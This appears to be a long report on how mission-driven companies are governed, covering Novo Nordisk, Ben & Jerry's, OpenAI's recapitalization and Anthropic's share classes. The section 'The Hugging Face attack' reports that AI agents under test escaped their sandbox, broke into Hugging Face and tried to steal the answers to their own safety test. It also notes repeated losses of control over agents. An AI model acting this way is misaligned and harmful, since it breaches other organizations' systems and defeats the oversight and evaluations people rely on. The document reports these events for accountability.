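The difference comes from two classes of shares. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, each A share has 100 votes and each B share has 10. The public can buy only B shares, and the foundation's articles bar the foundation from selling the A shares. The table combines that page's November 2024 figure for Novo Holdings' B shares with the share counts that Novo Nordisk reported to American regulators.

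| | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares, all held by Novo Holdings | 1,074.9 | 100 | 107,487 |
| B shares held by Novo Holdings | 177.6 | 10 | 1,776 |
| B shares held by others | 3,212.6 | 10 | 32,126 |
| Total | 4,465.0 | | 141,388 |

Novo Holdings, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns, has 1,252.4 million of Novo Nordisk's 4,465 million shares (28.1%) and 109,263 million of its 141,388 million votes (77.3%). Novo Nordisk could sell another 7.7 billion B shares to other investors, nearly tripling its share count, before the foundation lost its majority of the votes. The foundation would then own only about 10% of the company.

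Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than others, although in theory they should do badly because nobody in charge owns the profits. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they did better where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies lasted longer than companies with other owners, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

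That record may partly reflect which companies foundations get, since founders usually hand over a business that is already successful. A company with little debt is also more likely to survive whoever owns it. The studies are evidence against the idea that self-appointed guardians ruin a business, but they do not prove that giving a struggling company to a foundation would save it.

Foundation ownership does not guarantee steady results either. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, to 694 billion Danish kroner, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* reported a ten-year average return of 8.9%. Novo Holdings still received 15.4 billion kroner from its companies that year. A company with scattered shareholders might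 have attracted a takeover bid after such a fall in its share price, but nobody can buy Novo Nordisk without the foundation's consent.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with progressive political aims. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers, and Unilever bought the company in 2000. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An eleven-member board took "primary responsibility" for preserving the social mission and protecting the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only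 a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

The Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disputes in private for twenty years. The board says its objection in 2008 stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, settled that December, and sued again in 2024, accusing it of blocking the board's statements about Gaza and withholding promised payments.

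In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. New bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Ben & Jerry's presented the change as a way to protect the social mission. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two of eight directors, both linked to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

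On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. The judge held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names for the missed payments. Much like the Co-operative Bank's customers, the board had a list of powers but hardly any way to enforce them.

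Five days later the company named three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, economic equity and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The company also plans to replace its charitable foundation. VTDigger reported that Cohen believes the replacement is a new limited liability company, which would have different reporting requirements from a charity. In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing both companies for defamation.

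The independent board still exists, so the protection survives as a rule. But the previous directors lost control of the board when they lost their seats and the power to choose their successors. The new directors took office only in August, so it is too early to judge their conduct.

### The case against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, use Ben & Jerry's as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic. They call people like Ben & Jerry's independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because such people choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter argue that these guardians can do too much, as well as too little, which is the usual criticism because the organization needs its investors' money. Investors cannot dismiss the guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving an open-ended purpose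 well. The guardians may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission at once, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever lost money and the Israeli licensee gained stronger rights than it had before. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors had to leave. Several researchers known for their concern about safety left later.

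Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not remove this danger, because self-appointed directors still control the company. They doubt a similar crisis will happen soon but expect the risk to grow over decades as new guardians replace the present ones. They think Anthropic faces less risk because a large enough majority of its shareholders can end the trust that chooses most of its directors. That power also makes the trust less able to protect the mission. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried told Gioino (2026) that others might copy Anthropic if its arrangement works for 10 or 15 years.

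Fried and Reiter's evidence that the guardians harmed investors is weaker than it looks. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also published disappointing results and warned about rising commodity costs. Its chief executive later announced his retirement, but he had also failed to buy GSK's consumer health business. The pension funds' sales are firmer evidence, though New York's holding, one of the larger ones known, was only $111 million. Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

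The same events also support the view in *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, that the danger is a parent company nobody can check. The independent directors had no shares, no control of the staff and, as the court later held, little standing to sue. Unilever could get around them by transferring the Israeli business. On this reading, the directors failed because they had too little power, and Fried and Reiter's own account of the settlement fits that reading as well as theirs. Some investors also value the independent directors. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) described Magnum shareholders who asked how the company would preserve the board's independence, because they feared that the dispute would damage the brand.

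### Whether the device is new

Self-appointed people control the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which outvotes investors at Novo Nordisk. Self-appointed trustees also run the trust that holds about 80% of the votes at The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school. These examples contradict a literal reading of Fried and Reiter's claim that guardians of this kind have been "used only once before" OpenAI and Anthropic, at Ben & Jerry's.

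Fried and Reiter deal with these cases by limiting the claim to guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests from the start. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to pay for research grants, and the Hershey trust needs them for its pupils, so both want a profitable company. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* confirms that the grants depend on Novo Holdings' results. Fried and Reiter also exclude the German engineering group Bosch, the software maker Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia, whose mission guardians have no outside investors to overrule.

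With those exclusions the claim is roughly right, but it depends heavily on them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first stated purpose is to give its companies a stable basis for business and research, and its articles forbid it to sell the A shares. If a rival offered investors twice the market price for Novo Nordisk, the foundation would have to turn down any deal that required those shares. Investors would lose the gain because of a purpose they did not choose. The conflict is rarer than at OpenAI, but it concerns the most valuable decision a shareholder can make. Foundation-owned companies are therefore good evidence against a general rule that self-appointed guardians fail, but they don't show much about whether guardians can make a company give up profit year after year, because these foundations seldom ask for that.

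### What the survivors have in common

Those who control Crédit Agricole, Nationwide and Novo Nordisk also gain when the business does well. Crédit Agricole's regional banks receive dividends, Nationwide's members get better rates, and Novo Nordisk's foundation receives money for grants. A financial stake gives guardians a reason to avoid the kind of fight that Ben & Jerry's board started, but it also makes them less useful as a check on profit. A foundation that lives on dividends, for example, has little reason to stop its company from charging high prices for medicine.

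All three could also pay for most of their growth from profit. Crédit Agricole and Nationwide fit the description "steady profits and slow growth" better than Novo Nordisk, whose sales grew by 10% in 2025. But Novo Nordisk had been returning capital to investors through share buybacks until it suspended the program that year.

Faster growth would have made control harder to keep. Suppose again that demand grows by 20% a year while an organization earns 8% on its capital, and that it sells new shares to outsiders at book value each year to cover the gap. The number of shares must then rise by about 11% a year. Owners who started with the regional banks' 63.49% would lose their majority in the third year. A foundation with Novo's two share classes would keep its majority until the tenth. Nationwide's members would never lose theirs, but at the quoted price every extra £1 billion of deferred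 shares would cost them about £79 million a year. Investors could also refuse to buy more if the society missed a payment.

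## OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in late 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When its costs began to climb, it had no profits to draw on, unlike Crédit Agricole and Novo Nordisk. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, both times giving the need for capital as the main reason.

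### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders expected donations to cover its costs. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI explained that donations fell short because its models needed rapidly increasing amounts of computing power. GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. That is about 130-fold growth a year, whereas the organization in the earlier calculation fell behind when demand grew by 20%.

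In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit company that could take outside money while the nonprofit kept full control. Chan Loui reports that investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also told investors in the agreements to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since the company had no duty to make a profit or pay one out. It raised an estimated $20 billion or more on these terms, so for about five years it met a very large need for capital without giving up the cap or the nonprofit's control.

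In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their control of the company to dismiss Sam Altman, but a staff revolt soon brought him back. Nobody gave capital as the reason for the reversal. But the 2019 structure had given employees a claim on future profits, and critics argued that they were defending it. OpenAI called that accusation "outrageous" and said there was no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. Their motives are hard to establish from outside. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, but most of the directors who had used them lost their seats.

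Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has operated as an ordinary for-profit business since that month at the latest. OpenAI says the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors, a tighter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These changes improve procedure, but they do not show that the new board could dismiss a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep.

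### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares. It proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would lose control, receive a minority stake and make grants in health care, education and science. Investors added pressure in April 2025 with a $40 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion of it unless it restructured by the end of the year.

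A charity cannot drop its purpose just because the purpose is expensive. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI." They explained that a court would have to find that purpose unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful before OpenAI could change it. They considered only impracticability arguable, and doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would persuade a court.

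In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became a PBC with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

Investors kept funding OpenAI with a nonprofit choosing its directors, and by June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The need for capital therefore explains the end of the profit cap much better than it explains the December 2024 plan. Investors did, however, get a weaker form of nonprofit control than the one that had allowed the board to dismiss Altman.

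### The company's case for scale

OpenAI argues that it needs capital because of its mission. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, it says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society. By this reasoning, if OpenAI ran short of computing power, companies with no charitable purpose would build AGI first. In the 2025 letter, it cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. It also warned that AGI could end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities."

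The company adds that its size spreads the benefits of AI. More than 500 million people were using ChatGPT by May 2025, and OpenAI offered a free version. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists "democratization" first among its five principles. A more valuable company also makes the Foundation richer.

Wide free access is a benefit that a small research charity could not have provided. The argument about the race is weaker, because it supports raising more money for as long as rivals keep spending, and OpenAI's own spending gives them a reason to continue. The Charter does limit this, because OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. The mission could therefore succeed even if OpenAI came second. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI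 employee Page Hedley and lawyers from two advocacy groups, notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind it.

The case for scale also depends on OpenAI being a safer developer than the companies that would lead the field if it stayed small. Its conduct since the recapitalization is the best evidence of whether it is.

### What the Foundation gave up with the cap

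After the recapitalization, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. CalMatters valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion, which made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. This was far more than the roughly $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025 under OpenAI's first plan, partly because the company's value had risen.

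Before the change, the nonprofit had a stake of about 2%, according to press reports from 2023, plus everything above the caps on investors' returns. If investors had put in $20 billion, all with the full 100-times cap, they could have received up to $2 trillion before the nonprofit became entitled to the rest. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual caps. If they averaged 25 times, the limit would have been $500 billion. The table compares the nonprofit's share under each assumption with a flat 26%, leaving out the employees' caps and any later dilution.

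| Total OpenAI eventually pays its owners ($ trillion) | Old terms, caps of $2 trillion | Old terms, caps of $0.5 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 2.60 |

With caps totaling $2 trillion, the Foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI pays out less than about $2.7 trillion in all. With caps totaling $500 billion, the break-even point is about $680 billion. In both cases, the Foundation gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcome the caps existed for, in which one company captures a large part of the world's income. In return, it got a valuable stake it can start selling now.

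Two things reduce the Foundation's loss. First, every new investor under the old terms would have added another capped claim ahead of the nonprofit, so the more money OpenAI raised, the more it would have had to pay investors before the nonprofit got its reward. Second, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year and bring OpenAI's value to about $5 trillion, ten times its October 2025 value. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. On the first set of assumptions, it would have to lift the Foundation's stake from 26% to 60% to match the old terms.

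Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar conflict. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion, less than 26% of the June valuation, which suggests some dilution. If the Foundation's safety committee delayed a model and the company's value fell by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $10 billion in value.

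### The agreement with the two states

The states' bargaining power came from charity law, as in the hospital sales. OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would not object to the recapitalization, subject to nearly identical conditions. She acts for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes her review, which took more than a year and for which she hired the investment bank Moelis.

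The Foundation's control rests on a special share called Class N. Its holder alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- create new shares that vote on directors, apart from more of the existing Class B shares;
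- issue more Class N shares, or change its charter in a way that particularly harms their holder.

Other shareholders have one power that partly offsets this, because holders of two thirds of the votes can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26%, removing a director it supports would take about 90% of the remaining votes. If a share offering cut its stake to 15%, it would take 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

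The Foundation's board could also give up control, because the California agreement leaves it to the board to decide whether to relinquish the Class N share. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in the share's rights. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he would have to persuade a court to stop the change.

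The states obtained a stronger safety rule than the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit against purpose. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right to approve the company's safety decisions and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The weakness is that neither state published a definition of a "safety and security" issue, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is private.

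Unlike the hospital promises in Massachusetts, these commitments have no expiry date, and the California agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the state court in San Francisco. As at Quincy, the agreement sets no fixed payment for a breach. The table shows the main commitments and what the public could learn about them in the first year, mostly from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review.

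| Commitment | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | In force |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | In the company's charter; reviewers doubt the practice |
| Committee can delay or halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| Second director who serves only the Foundation, within a year | Appointed 9 September 2026 |
| Majority of the company's directors independent | Only Altman is an employee, but others have business ties |
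| Company gives the Foundation the staff and tools it needs, free | No sign of staff assigned to oversight |
| Public report each year on progress towards the mission | None by September; first report due soon after |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Nothing public |

### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's power to choose the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The California agreement addresses this by requiring yearly training for them on the duties they owe in each role. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

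For most of the first year, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that the motive was public relations. The appointment still matters because the Foundation gained a director who understands the technology and has no duty to the company's shareholders, although the two Foundation-only directors cannot outvote the other nine.

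The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Under the agreement, OpenAI's board judges whether its own directors are independent. Stakes in suppliers make that judgment harder for outsiders to rely on, though they do not prove that OpenAI paid too much.

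### The trial and the share offering

Elon Musk, an early director of OpenAI who later founded the rival xAI, sued over its departure from the nonprofit's original purpose. The case was on trial in May 2026. It did not undo the restructuring, and the Foundation still held the Class N share that September. The testimony gave the public its best view of how the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter said his committee had formally asked for delays to two model releases, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked about safety research staff and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

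Kolter's evidence suggests the committee does some real work. Taylor's answer is worrying because the states had allowed the recapitalization on the basis that the Foundation would oversee safety. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive.

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a share offering, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reported that the company had not settled the timing. The purpose was again to raise capital, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* noted that going public would let OpenAI invest more in the business as the AI race quickened.

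New shareholders would buy into a company whose controlling charity could end up with no money at stake. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board, and asked the federal securities regulator to require full disclosure of such risks. Selling would free the Foundation from its interest in a high share price, but would also make its directors the kind of guardians Fried and Reiter warn about, who have no money at stake.

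Days after the filing, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data, and the treatment of minors and older people, among other subjects. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating. States ask these questions of any large consumer business, and would probably have asked them whatever OpenAI's legal form.

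### The 20% promise and its successors

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing power, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received the promised share. OpenAI had made the promise in an announcement, so nobody outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI raises capital to buy computing power, and product teams could not use whatever Superalignment was using.

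The *OpenAI Report Card* lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has since dissolved, ending with the Preparedness team in 2026. It also accuses the company of dropping safety from its mission statement. The legal mission did not change in the restructuring, so this criticism concerns how OpenAI words its mission. Dissolving a team makes safety work harder for outsiders to measure, though the amount of work need not fall if the team's members continue it elsewhere in the company.

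Later commitments have involved more money but looser terms. The Foundation announced $25 billion for health and curing diseases and for technical work on "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its stake. A private foundation with the same assets would be legally required to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. The agreement with California sets no minimum share of money or computing power for safety research.

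OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking these rules and a California AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. In September the same group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

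In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the California law, which lets the state penalize the company for breaking the framework. Not For Private Gain found this enforceable framework narrower than the older document. Under the new framework OpenAI "may" consult outsiders, whereas the old one provided for outside testing. The new framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the old one also covers models it uses internally.

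### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own safety test. Not For Private Gain's review reconstructs the preceding weeks from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible.

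The safety clauses cover decisions about whether to stop a test. It is not public whether anyone told Kolter's committee about the earlier warnings, so the attack does not show whether the committee failed or never had the chance to act. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's case the most serious. To its credit, OpenAI slowed some training of its next model, Astra, and promised new safeguards.

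Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. These allegations have not been tested in court.

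The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies, so Bonta did not need the 2025 agreement to bring it. But by naming the Foundation, he treated the charity that was supposed to restrain the company as a party to the company's conduct.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. On the day of the suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The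 pilot gives outside specialists access that Kolter's part-time committee may lack the staff to use. OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and nothing in its agreement with California requires the company to continue it.

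## Anthropic

People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors and was never part of a charity, so its sale of shares to the public in November 2026 was not a conversion. The sale showed that a company with a mission could raise about $117 billion without giving investors control, and it left Anthropic's founders with more power than before.

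Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general can use charity law to hold it to its purpose, as California's attorney general can with OpenAI. Its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation (PBC) is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets holders of 2% of a PBC's shares sue over how its directors balance that purpose against profit, and in a listed company a stake worth $2 million is enough. Listing has therefore allowed many more people to sue, but most of them bought the shares to make money. How well the mission is protected depends mainly on who chooses the directors.

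### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. Two carry a claim on profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
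| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who would weigh profit against the public interest when its decisions had consequences far beyond the company. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew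 without limit. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no say in strategy or daily management, so they can influence a decision about a model mainly through the directors they pick.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, which the founders control. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ordinary shareholders elected two of those three before the offering, and holders of preferred shares, which were sold to private investors, elected the third. Private investors therefore lost the one seat they had filled themselves, despite having invested a great deal of money.

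### Why new shares do not weaken the special ones

Selling shares to outsiders usually reduces existing shareholders' portion of the votes. Even Crédit Agricole's regional banks or Novo Nordisk's foundation would lose their majority if their companies sold enough new shares. Selling new shares doesn't reduce the voting power of Anthropic's special shares.

The founders' Class F share always has 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes grows as other shareholders' votes do. If the Class A shares have A votes between them, the founders' share has A × 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004 times A. With 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share has 10.04 billion. If the company sells another 10 billion Class A shares, the founders' share has 20.08 billion. Class N shares have no general votes, so selling more of them does not change the founders' number of votes.

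The trust has the right to fill a majority of the board's seats, rather than a percentage of the vote, so issuing more shares does not dilute its power. Anyone who wanted to weaken it would have to change the charter, for instance by adding directors whom the trust did not choose.

Anthropic's seven founders could keep control while owning a very small share of the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 10% of the company. If they all keep their pledges, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general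 vote. At the offering price of $83 a share, each would have about $4 billion left, so they would still lose a lot if the company did badly.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, the trust's designers described a way for shareholders to overrule it. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and the required majority would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The designers called the trust a "modest experiment". Critics thought the shareholders' ability to overrule the trust left it powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

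loops found that the charter in force just before the offering had no clause letting shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and urged the company to publish it.

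The offering changed who could use such a power. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who covers AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Outside shareholders cannot win a general vote without the founders, because they never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Fried and Reiter had thought Anthropic less risky than OpenAI because Anthropic's investors could end the trust. That reasoning now applies mainly to the founders and employees.

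This protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it weaker against the people it oversees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board and belong to the founders' voting group. If the trust's directors tried to dismiss a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, the founders and employees would probably be on the same side. If the founders wanted to drop a safety commitment that the staff cared about, the employees could refuse to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave, while Anthropic's employees could either vote or threaten to leave.

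The trust has also been slow to use its power. It had the right to fill four seats, a majority of the board, but loops reported that on 7 October 2026 it had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty for about five months, since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

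### What happens as founders leave

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote their share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders may name successors, in order of preference, and keep the names confidential. Investors therefore cannot know who might one day help cast the deciding vote. Mann, an employee since 2021 whom the company often calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

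Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors in the ordinary way. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust would then in effect run the company.

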